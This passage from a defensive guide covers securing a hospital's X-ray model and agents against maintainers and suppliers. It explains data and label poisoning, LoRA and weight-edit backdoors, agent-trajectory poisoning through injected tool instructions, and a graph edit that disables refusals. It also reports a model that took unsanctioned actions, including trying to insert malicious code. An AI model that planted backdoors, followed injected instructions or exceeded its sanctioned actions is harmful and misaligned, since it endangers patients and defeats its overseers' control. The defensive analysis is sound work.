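| AC-5, separation of duties | Divide sensitive work among several people | Let the maintenance firm retrain the model but have a hospital engineer install it |
| MA-2, controlled maintenance | Approve and record the work, then check that security controls still function | Confirm after each visit that logging is still on |
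| MA-3, maintenance tools | Approve, control and monitor the tools | Inspect scripts and memory sticks before use |
| MA-4, nonlocal maintenance | Approve and monitor remote work, and disconnect at the end | Open the firm's remote login separately for each job |
| MA-5, maintenance personnel | Keep a list of authorised maintainers and supervise the rest competently | Name the firm's four technicians and give each an account |
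| AU-9, protection of audit information | Guard logs against unauthorised reading, editing and deletion | Keep the logs on a computer that the firm cannot reach |
| PS-4, personnel termination | Withdraw access and recover property when someone leaves | Cancel accounts, keys and badges on the day |
| PS-7, external personnel security | Set rules for contractors' staff and require notice when they leave | Write a notice period into the contract |

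#### Separate people for making and approving a change

At present the maintenance firm's login can replace the live model. The hospital can restrict that login to a holding folder and allow only a hospital engineer to move files from there into service. Similarly, it can let the firm propose a new alert threshold but require a radiologist and an administrator to approve it. The system's permissions have to enforce these restrictions, because a technician can ignore a written procedure, as the xAI employee apparently did.

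The firm's shared login would undermine these controls, because if the firm made and approved its own changes, nobody could tell whether two people had taken part or one person had done both.

#### Access that expires

NIST suggests giving maintainers who are called in at short notice temporary credentials that work once or for a very limited time. The hospital could do the same for planned visits. If each of the 20 retrainings takes eight hours and each of the 60 library patches takes two, the firm needs access for 280 hours in five years, but its permanent login is open for about 43,800. Opening the login only for scheduled work would cut the time in which a thief could use a stolen password by more than 99%.

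An expiring login protects much less against a dishonest technician, who can act during the visit. The technician could also leave behind a scheduled task, a program that the server runs automatically at a later date, which would still run after the login expired. The hospital should compare the lists of scheduled tasks and accounts from before and after every visit.

#### Checks on maintenance tools

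Even an honest technician with a clean record can unknowingly bring in hostile code on a laptop, in a diagnostic program or on a memory stick. MA-3 includes inspecting tools for improper modification and checking diagnostic media for malicious code before use. For a machine-learning system, the tools include the retraining script and the program that calculates the test score. The hospital can keep its own copies of both and have the technician run them on a hospital computer. A technician who needs a different version can submit it as a change, with a reason, before the visit.

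#### Logs that the maintainer cannot edit

The maintenance firm has administrator rights on the X-ray servers, so it can delete anything stored on them, including the logs. The servers should send each log entry to a separate computer as soon as they create it. A technician could still switch off the logging, but this would leave a gap that someone checking the logs could see.

The log should contain the technician's name, the commands they ran, the old and new values of any changed setting, and the hash of every model file before and after the work. An entry with only "model updated, maintenance firm" would not help an investigator much two years later.

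#### Removal of access on departure

The hospital might never hear that a technician has left the maintenance firm. PS-7 therefore requires the contractor to tell the customer, within a time the customer sets, when someone with access leaves or moves to other work. The hospital should also guard against the firm forgetting, for example by making every account expire after three months unless the firm confirms that the person still works there and still needs the account.

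Cancelling a departing technician's account may leave other ways in, such as a shared password the technician knows or an access key they copied into a script. The labelling firm's upload page needs the same attention, because the firm's workers join and leave without the hospital's knowledge.

### Supervised sessions and the "digital escorts"

When the only person who can do a repair lacks permission to touch the system, the usual solution is to supervise them. NIST's control MA-5 requires the supervisor to have both the necessary authorisation and the technical competence. FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, publishes the same control and advises providers to document any nationality requirements for maintenance staff. For remote work, NIST requires the owner to approve and monitor the session, use strong authentication, keep records and close the connection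 afterwards.

Microsoft ran a large supervision scheme of this kind for nearly a decade. The US Defense Department required anyone handling its sensitive data to be a US citizen or permanent resident, but Microsoft depended on engineers around the world. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that engineers in China had been helping to maintain the department's cloud systems through American "digital escorts". An engineer took on a support request and met an escort on a video call. The engineer sent commands, and the escort, who held a security clearance, pasted them into the federal system.

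The authorised escorts often lacked the necessary technical skill. One contractor's team of about 50 handled hundreds of these exchanges a month. The contractor advertised the job with pay from $18 an hour and required a clearance, but listed technical skills only as desirable. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort told ProPublica. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the scheme, agreed that an escort would not recognise a harmful script with a harmless name. He thought the scheme was valuable because it provided a recording and a witness, and that an engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

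Microsoft replied that its engineers abroad had no direct access to customers' systems or data. It said that escorts received training, that a US employee reviewed requests through an internal process called Lockbox, and that automated reviews looked for weaknesses in code. Lockbox could have caught some commands that an escort did not understand, but outsiders cannot judge how many because Microsoft declined to explain how it worked.

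There is no public evidence that any of the engineers tampered with anything. The reports do not concern a machine-learning model, but an owner who runs a model on a rented cloud depends on the same kind of maintenance. The main worry was coercion. Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, told ProPublica that a Chinese citizen or company would find it hard to refuse a direct request from the security services. An engineer who had passed every background check could therefore still become a risk later.

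#### What changed afterwards

Microsoft said in July that it would stop using engineers in China for the Defense Department's cloud. In August the department sent the company a letter of concern, ordered an outside audit and began investigating whether the engineers had put anything into the code, ProPublica reported. New rules in September barred personnel from adversarial countries and required escorts to be technically qualified in the system they give access to, according to ProPublica. Logs had to identify the escort and the engineer and record the commands they ran and the settings they changed.

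The ban became law in December 2025. Published summaries differ on whom it covers. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people physically located in certain countries, while GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) describes a ban on citizens of those countries, even when an American supervises them. An owner who wants a similar rule has to choose between the two. A rule based on location addresses the pressure a government can put on people within its borders, but a rule based on citizenship also excludes people who left years ago.

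The Pentagon did not respond when ProPublica asked that month about the status of the inquiries, and no findings seem to have appeared since. Senior officials had been unaware of the scheme. Microsoft said it had disclosed the scheme, but ProPublica reported that the company's 2025 security plan did not mention China or foreign engineers. The hospital could avoid a similar surprise by asking its maintenance firm for the name, employer and working location of everyone who will connect to the servers or dictate commands to someone who does.

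### When the two-person rule fails

The two-person rule requires one person to make a change and another to approve it before it takes effect. Suppose one technician in a hundred would install a hostile change, and the reviewer is equally likely to be dishonest. If honest reviewers always recognise a hostile change, one gets through only when both people are dishonest, which happens in one change in 10,000. If honest reviewers recognise only 30% of hostile changes, about 0.7% of all changes are hostile and get through, which is 70 times as many. Almost all of these are approved by an honest reviewer who did not understand the change.

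The digital escorts were in that position, and so is anyone who reviews a model's weights, however skilled. A hospital engineer can still read the retraining script, look through a sample of the new images and labels, and compare the settings, so the hospital should ask the firm to submit all of these with the weights. The engineer should also be able to reject a change because it is too hard to understand. Otherwise the firm can get almost anything approved by making it complicated.

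#### Collusion

The calculation also assumed that the two people's honesty was unrelated. Two technicians from one firm have the same manager, and an intruder in the firm's systems may control both accounts. The second signature should therefore come from outside the firm. NIST suggests rotating the people who give dual authorisation, which makes collusion harder to sustain. A hospital with only two qualified engineers can't rotate much, but it could pay an independent specialist to re-examine a few approved changes each year, chosen at random after approval so that nobody can predict which changes will be checked.

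#### Emergency work

If the X-ray server fails overnight, waiting for a second engineer could harm patients. NIST advises organisations to weigh the risks of dual authorisation where safety requires an immediate response. Most organisations therefore keep an emergency procedure that one person can use alone.

A dishonest technician can avoid review by crashing a server and making the change as an emergency repair, which is easier than fooling a reviewer. The hospital can make this less useful by limiting what one person can change in an emergency. One person could restart the server or restore the last approved model, but could not install a new one. Any other emergency change would lapse after 24 hours unless a second person approved it. Meanwhile, radiologists could read the X-rays in order of arrival, which would be slower but would not depend on the model.

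#### Signs that the rule has stopped working

A failing review process usually leaves evidence in its own records. The hospital should look for:

- approvals that came seconds after the request, or after the change was already live
- a reviewer who has not refused or questioned anything for a year
- the same two people approving each other's work
- a growing share of changes that used the emergency route
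- live files or settings with no matching approval.

A live file without an approval is the most serious mismatch, because it means someone can bypass the review. A computer can compare live files with approvals every night. In the May incident at xAI, this check could have raised an alarm no matter how the employee bypassed the review.

Clean records do not prove that the reviewer can spot a hostile change. The hospital can test this by submitting harmless but improper changes, such as a batch of deliberately mislabelled X-rays, and withdrawing them before they reach the live system. Ten such tests a year would be a lot for a small team, and even a perfect score would leave some doubt, because a reviewer who misses a quarter of improper changes has about a 6% chance of catching ten in a row. A failure is more informative, since one missed change shows that the reviewer needs better tools,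 more time or more training.

### AI agents as maintainers

AI agents now do some maintenance work. These programs use a language model to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. An agent might read an error report, edit the code, run the tests and submit the repair. Like a technician, it needs a login and permission to change things, and it can make the same mistakes. An outsider can also mislead it by hiding instructions in a file or web page that it reads, which is called prompt injection.

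An agent may also exceed its instructions without any outsider's involvement. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which one of the company's models took unsanctioned actions, including trying to insert malicious code into an open-source project. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), from the government institute that ran the test, recommends limits that hold even if a model tries to exceed them, and monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

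The hospital can apply the controls for technicians to AI agents with a few changes. Each agent should have its own account, because if it uses a technician's, the log will attribute the agent's actions to the technician. Its access should end when the task does, and it should be able to connect only to the addresses the task requires. It should not be able to approve changes, edit the logs or give itself new permissions. Someone at the maintenance firm should be answerable for each agent's work.

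A high volume of changes makes review harder. If an agent submits 40 small repairs in a day and a proper review takes 15 minutes, the engineer needs ten hours to review them all. The engineer will probably end up approving changes a few seconds apart. The hospital would do better to cap the number of changes an agent can submit than to let the engineer rush to keep up.

A second agent can help by checking the first one's work, but it does not satisfy the two-person rule if both run on the same model, because they may miss the same problems and the same hidden instruction could mislead both. A different model is a better reviewer, but a person should still approve any change to the weights, the alert threshold or the tests.

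## Upgrades that change the model itself

When hospital engineers approve a retrained X-ray model, they rely on the company that trained it and on another company that labelled the training images. A tamperer can add hidden behaviour through the images, the labels, the training run, an adapter or an edit to the finished model file, and each route requires different access.

| Route | Access it needs | Who usually has it during maintenance |
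|---|---|---|
| Retraining data | Adding or altering examples | Data vendors, and anyone who can upload to the shared image store |
| Labels | Changing the answers attached to examples | Labelling firms and their subcontractors |
| Fine-tuning | Running the training, with control of its data and script | The maintenance firm, or a cloud provider that runs the job |
| Adapter | Supplying a small file that the owner loads alongside the model | Consultants, or strangers who publish adapters on public sites |
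| Direct edit | Overwriting the model file | The maintenance firm, storage administrators, and anyone who steals their accounts |

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller or more specialised set of examples. The maintenance firm fine-tunes the X-ray model every quarter on a mixture of old and new images.

### How training plants a backdoor

During training, a program shows the model an example, measures how wrong the model's answer is (the loss) and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The program goes through the training set many times to make the total loss as small as it can.

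A backdoor needs two operations. One, *T*, puts the trigger into an input. The other, *r*, turns the right answer into the attacker's answer. If a training set mixes clean examples with triggered ones, the program minimises their combined loss:

*L*(*θ*) = [sum of ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) over the clean examples] + [sum of ℓ(*f*(*T*(*x*)), *r*(*y*)) over the triggered examples]

Here *θ* is all the weights, *f*(*x*) is the answer a model with those weights gives to input *x*, *y* is the right answer, and ℓ is the loss on one example. At the hospital, *T* could add a small mark to the corner of an X-ray, and *r* could change "collapsed lung" to "normal".

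Lowering one of the two sums rarely raises the other. It would if they contained the same inputs with different answers, but every input in the second sum contains the trigger and almost none in the first does. A network with millions of weights can usually fit both, giving the right answer for ordinary X-rays and the attacker's answer for marked ones. The first sum ends up about as small as it would have been without the poison.

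The hospital's acceptance test measures little except the first sum. Suppose 2 of its 2,000 test X-rays contain something like the mark. If the model is otherwise as accurate as one without a backdoor, the backdoor can change only those two answers, so accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. Chance alone has a much larger effect. A model that classifies 90% of all X-rays correctly would score between roughly 88.7% and 91.3% in 95 out of 100 such tests.

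Accuracy can fall noticeably if the model cannot easily distinguish the trigger from ordinary features, or if the attacker uses so many poisoned examples that they crowd out the clean ones. One of the three triggers in the stop-sign experiment caused such a drop. An attacker who can train several versions will keep the one with the smallest drop.

### Poisoned images and false labels

Suppose that a company supplying new X-rays for the retraining employs a dishonest worker. The attack could go like this:

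1. The worker chooses a mark that ordinary X-rays hardly ever contain.
2. The worker adds it to a few hundred images of collapsed lungs and labels them normal.
3. The company delivers these among thousands of honest images.
4. The maintenance firm, which may be entirely honest, retrains the model on all of them.
5. The hospital tests the model on X-rays without the mark, gets a good score and installs it.
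6. Months later, someone adds the mark to a patient's X-ray, and the model moves that patient down the list.

The attacker needs access to both the training images and the patient's X-ray, which rules out many people who could get access to only one.

A labelling firm usually can't alter the images, but it can choose which ones to mislabel. If it marked collapsed lungs as normal only in patients with one brand of pacemaker, the pacemaker could become the trigger. Nobody would have to alter an X-ray, either in the training set or later.

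Poisoned examples have to survive whatever cleaning the data goes through. For models that write or analyse software, *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) gives three requirements: the poisoned program must still compile, it must behave as the original did, and its trigger must be rare in normal code. A poisoned X-ray would similarly have to open without errors and look plausible at a glance.

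This mechanism should carry over to real retraining, since ordinary training runs minimise the same kind of total. The success rates from experiments carry over less well, because researchers choose the poison, know what it will be mixed with and can try again if it fails. A labelling worker may not know which images the maintenance firm will keep, whether a colleague will label the same ones, or how long the training will run.

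### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

Earlier studies of poisoning in a language model's initial training usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to attack because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in the largest experiment of its kind at the time. The research team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

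The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The standard training set had 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the two smaller sizes, the researchers also tried half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and trained three models for each combination.

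The team planted a harmless behaviour in which a backdoored model would write normally until a trigger phrase appeared, then produce gibberish. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with the trigger phrase and ended in several hundred random tokens. The team chose this behaviour because they could measure it during training, without first teaching the model to follow instructions.

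The attack's effect was measured by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the writing had visibly broken down. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, models of every size ended with a rise of more than 200. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, yet they worked about equally well on both.

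#### A fixed count compared with a fixed percentage

The difference matters to anyone who checks training data by sampling it. Suppose a clinic trains on 20,000 X-rays and a national network trains on 2 million, and an attacker needs either 1% of the images or a fixed 250.

| | Clinic | National network |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 20,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Poisoned images needed, if the attacker needs 1% | 200 | 20,000 |
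| Poisoned images needed, if the attacker needs a fixed count | 250 | 250 |
| Share of the training set that 250 images make up | 1.25% | 0.0125% |
| Chance that a random sample of 500 contains any of the 250 | 99.8% | About 6% |

If the attacker needs to poison 1% of the training images, poisoning the network's model takes 100 times as much work as poisoning the clinic's. If the attacker needs only 250 images, the work is the same for both models, and the poisoned images are much harder to find in the network's data. The network would have to examine 50,000 images to have the same chance as the clinic of seeing a poisoned one, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it.

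The figure of 250 comes from work on text and one simple behaviour, so it may not be right for the hospital's own model. But a poisoned batch could still do harm even if the rest of the training set is large.

#### Later training and harder behaviours

Souly and colleagues did not establish whether their backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, or whether more complicated behaviour would need more poisoned data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's program when it encountered a trigger.

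The backdoor survived, but this harder behaviour required far more poisoned text. When 0.1% of the training text was poisoned and the trigger was a company's name in a file path, the largest agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%. A single run with the rare string used only 2,500 poisoned documents, still ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study, and the figure was 1.4%.

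Ordinary tests again failed to reveal the poisoning. After their initial training, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the unpoisoned one scored 58.3%. The attack's success also increased with model size across the range Hu and colleagues had the resources to test, though their largest model was much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

Most owners never do this initial training themselves. They are exposed to it through the supplier of their starting model, and the people with access include anyone who can publish text that the supplier might collect. Fine-tuning is closer to maintenance. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and found that the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned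 examples. The same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

Developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. Researchers know less about how practical such an attack would be than about poisoning public web pages.

### When clean data makes the poison stronger

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where adding clean examples strengthens poison instead of weakening it.

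Their simplest experiment used a small network that could already read handwritten digits. They trained it further on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. They then put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, digits that had never carried it in training. The network read 9.8% of these as 7. Adding 9,000 unpatched, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 to the training set raised the figure to 60.5%. The network read almost no unpatched digits as 7.

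From the poisoned images alone, the network could learn to label either low digits or anything with the patch as 7. Clean images of low digits ruled out the first rule, so the network relied more on the patch. Adding the same number of clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead of low digits lowered the figure to 6.2%, so the size of the training set was not the cause. The patch nearly always worked on the digits 0 to 4, with or without the extra clean data. The clean images of low digits therefore spread an existing backdoor to digits the attacker never touched.

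The effect was larger in a language model. The team told one copy of the model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German. A second copy, trained on 5,000 of them, never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained the name, and never otherwise. Training longer on the 5,000 lists alone did not produce the effect.

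Clarke and colleagues explain the pattern with a formula for the share of the unwanted behaviour, *S*, that appears when the model meets the trigger:

*S* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *qN*))

*P* is the number of poisoned examples and *N* the number of clean ones. *q* ranges from 0, for clean data unrelated to the poison, to 1, for clean data that matches the poison in everything except the trigger and the unwanted behaviour. The constants *a* and *c* describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The trigger is a small feature, so *c* is much larger than *a*.

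The paper sets *a* to 50 and *c* to 1,500, which gives an *S* of about 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises *S* to 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. These figures resemble the German results, but that doesn't test the formula, because the team chose the constants for illustration. The formula also doesn't explain why another model learned the behaviour from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

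The clean data in these experiments was part of the same training run as the poison, so the results don't imply that later retraining a backdoored model on clean data would strengthen its backdoor. But they are a problem for an owner who tests each delivery separately. Suppose the hospital trained a trial model on a labelling firm's new batch and found nothing wrong. The maintenance firm would then mix that batch with thousands of similar clean X-rays, the condition in which the effect was strongest. Training the trial model on the full mixture would be more informative.

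The hospital shouldn't expect the same percentages. Apart from the digit reader, the experiments used two small language models, and nearly all of those experiments trained adapters. The German backdoor also needed at least about 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones.

Reading training examples one at a time can also miss harmful data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., Anthropic, October 2026) found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model behave harmfully.

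### Fine-tuning contractors and adapters

A dishonest fine-tuning contractor has a much easier job than a dishonest labeller, because the contractor controls both sums in the training objective and does not have to get anything past a data check. The contractor can add triggered examples, repeat them as often as necessary, test whether the backdoor works and then delete the examples. The hospital receives a training set that looks clean and a new model file, and it has no easy way to tell that the model was trained on a different set.

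An adapter lets the contractor do this without changing the original model. The common method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model stores many of its weights in large tables, or matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix, *W*, as it is and trains two thin ones, *A* and *B*, whose product the computer adds to it:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner width of 16, *A* and *B* together contain 131,072, or 0.8% as many. The adapter therefore takes little computation to train and is easy to send. An owner who checks the original model's hash will find it unchanged, but the system's behaviour depends on both files, so the adapter needs its own hash and tests.

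*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by Patrik Mada of the AI security software company AISLE, describes an experiment that shows how little this takes. Mada trained adapters for five open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. The models came from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, and had between 8 billion and 117 billion weights. Each adapter made its model insert one harmless marker line whenever it repaired code from the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

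About a third of the 2,500 training examples contained the marker. Many of the clean examples were deliberate near misses, such as the same kind of bug in a different operating system, which taught the models to respond specifically to Linux. The models recognised the code from its file paths and style, so the trigger had no fixed wording that a reviewer could search for. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours on a single processor, and Mada puts the computing cost at about $30.

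In 941 tests per model, the marker appeared in every Linux repair and in no other. Every repair also fixed the intended bug. The perfect score deserves some caution because, although 463 of the 613 Linux tests used files that Mada had kept out of training, those tests covered only four files and their format resembled the training examples. A real attacker would also want to insert something more harmful than a marker, and a reviewer might find that easier or harder to spot.

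Planting a backdoor in a coding agent, which carries out a whole programming task instead of a single repair, takes more elaborate training. *Kerkoporta* (2026) describes a method that plants the backdoor with LoRA fine-tuning, then applies reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts at a task. The second stage used 100 to 200 different tasks and four data-centre processors. A medium-sized contractor could rent that much equipment for an ordinary job.

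In October 2026, Pillar Security, another AI security vendor, announced a backdoor called BadEngram in open-weight language models. The Datatech Times' *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026) draws on the company's announcement, so owners should treat it as a vendor's finding until someone else reproduces it. The finding is a reason to ask which open-weight model a contractor started from, but it is weak evidence of how often such models contain backdoors.

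Laboratory results apply better to tampering through fine-tuning than to data poisoning, because a fine-tuning contractor has nearly as much control as the researcher. The main difference is that the contractor must also predict what inputs the system will receive in service. A firm that has maintained a hospital's model for five years knows which scanners the hospital uses, how it crops the images and what the acceptance test looks like. A stranger who publishes an adapter on a public site knows none of this and would have to choose a trigger common enough to appear in some user's inputs. The review *Agents of Chaos* (2026) points out that such an adapter can lie dormant until it encounters a particular prompt or task.

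### Agents that learn from recordings

Suppose the hospital also uses an AI agent to book follow-up appointments. To upgrade it, the maintenance firm could record a stronger agent doing the work, then train the hospital's smaller one to imitate the recordings. This is cheaper than paying people to demonstrate thousands of bookings, but anything that misleads the stronger agent during recording can end up in the smaller one's training set.

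In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of attacking such an upgrade. The attacker could supply poisoned recordings, supply a starting model with a backdoor, or plant instructions in a web page or tool that the stronger agent used while being recorded. Most of the attacks aimed to make the finished agent send private information to an outside server.

In the first attack, the team added poisoned recordings to 4,000 clean ones of customer service at a simulated shop. Adding 40 had no effect, but 80 made the agent leak data in 1% of triggered tasks, and 100 made it do so in 97%. An agent that browsed websites leaked nothing until at least 225 poisoned examples were added, and with 454 it leaked data in 99% of triggered tasks. The poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as agents trained on clean recordings. Because the threshold is so sharp, a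 batch that seems harmless in a small trial could become dangerous when combined with a second batch from the same source.

The attack's success depended on the choice of trigger. With 5% poison, an ordinary-looking trigger worked 98.2% of the time on the web agent, while a string of random-looking codes worked 8.4% of the time. Raising the share of poison to 25% increased the random-looking trigger's success rate to 59.0%, but it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 21.6% to 11.4%, a drop that an owner's ordinary tests could catch.

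The starting-model attack needs a dishonest or compromised model supplier but no help from the contractor. Boisvert and colleagues backdoored models, then fine-tuned them on clean recordings, as an honest contractor would. The agents got better at their tasks but kept the backdoor.

#### Poison from the agent's surroundings

The attack through web pages and tools needs the least access, because the attacker never touches the training set. At the shop, the team hid instructions in the output of a tool that seemed to keep compliance records. Recordings of the stronger agent obeying them made up 200 of the 4,000 training examples. After training, the smaller agent obeyed the same instructions every time it encountered them, up from 17% of the time before. For the web agent, the rate rose from 41% to 92%.

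The shop agent's rate of completed tasks also rose from 23% to 44%, so its owner would have seen performance almost double and had little reason to investigate further. The best of four commercial and open screening models caught 69% of the poisoned web recordings. More than 370 remained, well above the 225 at which the web agent began to leak data.

During maintenance, anyone who controls the pages and tools that the agent visits has this kind of access. At the hospital, that would include the supplier of the booking software and perhaps the clinics to which the hospital refers patients. Their difficulty is getting the agent to encounter their instructions often enough. The researchers could ensure this because they ran the simulated websites. An outside supplier might appear in very few recordings, or in all of them if every booking goes through its software.

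#### Coding agents

Microsoft security researchers have raised the same concern about coding agents. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead such an agent to run an attacker's commands. A dataset supplier has the access needed to poison the data, and anyone who provides or stores the checkpoint has the access needed to tamper with the weights.

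The hospital could be exposed even if it never buys a coding agent. If its maintenance firm uses one to patch the X-ray servers, a backdoored agent could misuse the firm's login. The hospital's table of entry points should therefore list the agent's model supplier as having indirect write access to the servers.

### Editing the weights directly

A person who can overwrite the model file doesn't need training data, labels or a scheduled retraining to tamper with it. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) demonstrated this on language models that work as agents. Their method, Lazarus, changes fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up each layer of the network.

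The last layer of neurons produces its output by adding up their contributions:

output = *a*₁(*h*)*w*₁ + *a*₂(*h*)*w*₂ + … + *a*ₙ(*h*)*w*ₙ

Here *h* is the information coming into the layer. For each neuron, *a*(*h*) is how strongly it responds and *w* is what it adds to the output when it does. Some neurons have an *a*(*h*) close to zero on ordinary text, so removing them would change almost nothing. Lazarus rewrites a few of these to respond strongly to the trigger, each pushing the model towards one token of the attacker's command. They still add almost nothing on ordinary text, so benchmark scores barely change. The command can be very short, because it only has to download a longer program.

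In an 8-billion-weight model built for computer commands, the team edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the layer. They needed only 23 recorded tasks to tune the edit. The model then produced the command in 98.8% of triggered tests and in none of the ordinary ones. In a 27-billion-weight model, a similar edit worked 51% of the time with 23 recorded tasks and 84% with about 2,400.

The method requires knowing the agent's command format, because the agent program ignores text in any other format. When Zeng and colleagues tested one edited model with a format they had not used to prepare it, the model produced the exact command only 40% of the time. This would hinder an outsider more than a maintenance contractor, who can look up the format.

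Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026). The company warns that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could give someone the necessary access, even to a model its owner developed in-house. At the hospital, the people with that access are the maintenance firm's four technicians, the file server's administrators and anyone who has obtained one of their passwords.

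Lazarus would not work unchanged on the X-ray model, which produces a score instead of a command. However, Zeng and colleagues cite earlier work that planted backdoors in image classifiers by editing their weights. The hospital's appointment agent would be a closer match for Lazarus. An attacker with access to the agent's model file could edit the weights on any night between two retrainings, when nobody expects the file to change.

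## Tampering with the software around the model

Someone who cannot change a model's weights can still change its behaviour by altering the software that opens, converts and runs it. Suppose the maintenance firm is replacing the language model in the hospital's appointment agent with a newer open-weight one. A hospital engineer has tested the new model on a powerful computer, approved it and recorded the hash of its weights. A technician must now get it running on the hospital's smaller server, which takes six steps.

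| Step | What could go wrong | Who could cause it | Why the recorded hash would still match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the model file | Code in the download runs | Whoever published the model | The code does not need to alter the weights |
| Export the model to a deployment format | The exported model contains extra operations | Whoever exports or repackages it | The weights stay the same |
| Compress it to fit the server | Hidden behaviour appears | The supplier of the model or of an adapter | The engineer approved the uncompressed file |
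| Compile it for the server's processor | Hidden behaviour appears | The model's supplier | The engineer approved the uncompiled file |
| Set up how requests reach it | A template adds secret instructions | Whoever repackages the model | The template is separate from the weights |
| Install the libraries it needs | A new release contains hostile code | An intruder in the library's project | The libraries are separate from the model |

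If the engineer hashed every file in the download, the hospital could detect later changes to any of them, but not anything malicious that was already in the download.

### Model files that run code

Many older model files use pickle, the Python language's built-in format for saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and the program that opens the file carries them out. These instructions can call almost any function on the computer, so a malicious file can copy passwords or install another program before the technician first uses the model, and then load good weights. The code runs with the permissions of the person who opened the file, and a technician installing a model usually has many.

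Weight-only formats such as safetensors prevent this by leaving out the instructions. The file lists the name, size and number type of each of the model's tables, followed by the numbers themselves. The loading program only copies these numbers into memory. The hospital can require such a format. If a model comes only as a pickle file, the technician can convert it on an isolated computer that holds no passwords.

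A model download can contain unsafe code even if its weights file is safe. Some models come with their own Python files, and a common loading library has a setting that allows them to run. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample script that loads a compressed Llama model with this setting switched on. A technician who copies such a script gives the model's publisher the same chance to run code during loading as a pickle file would.

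The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) reports 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. These are scanner warnings, so the number of files that are actually malicious is unknown and probably far smaller.

### Extra operations in the computation graph

Engineers often export a finished model to a format such as ONNX, which stores the weights together with the computation graph. The graph specifies the operations the model performs and how results pass between them. Anyone who can edit the file can add operations without retraining the model.

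In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) used this to disable the safety training of two small language models. They ran 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests through each model and measured the average difference in its internal activity between the two sets. This difference is roughly the signal that leads the model to refuse. They then added operations that remove the signal only when a request contains a trigger phrase. The original models complied with none of a set of harmful requests, while the altered ones complied with 62% and 70%. The altered models took about 1.2% longer to answer, or 5 milliseconds in 400.

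The team also disguised the trigger check as an ordinary multiplication, so a reviewer looking for an obvious "if" in the graph would not find one. Retraining may not remove the backdoor, because it changes the weights but not the graph. The survey of architectural backdoors reports that they survive retraining, although Schulz and colleagues did not test this on their own models.

They recommend hashing or signing the whole graph and comparing it with a stored copy at each deployment. The hospital engineer could also repeat the export on a hospital computer with the same software version and compare the two lists of operations. An operation that appears only in the technician's version needs an explanation.

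### Models that change when someone compresses them

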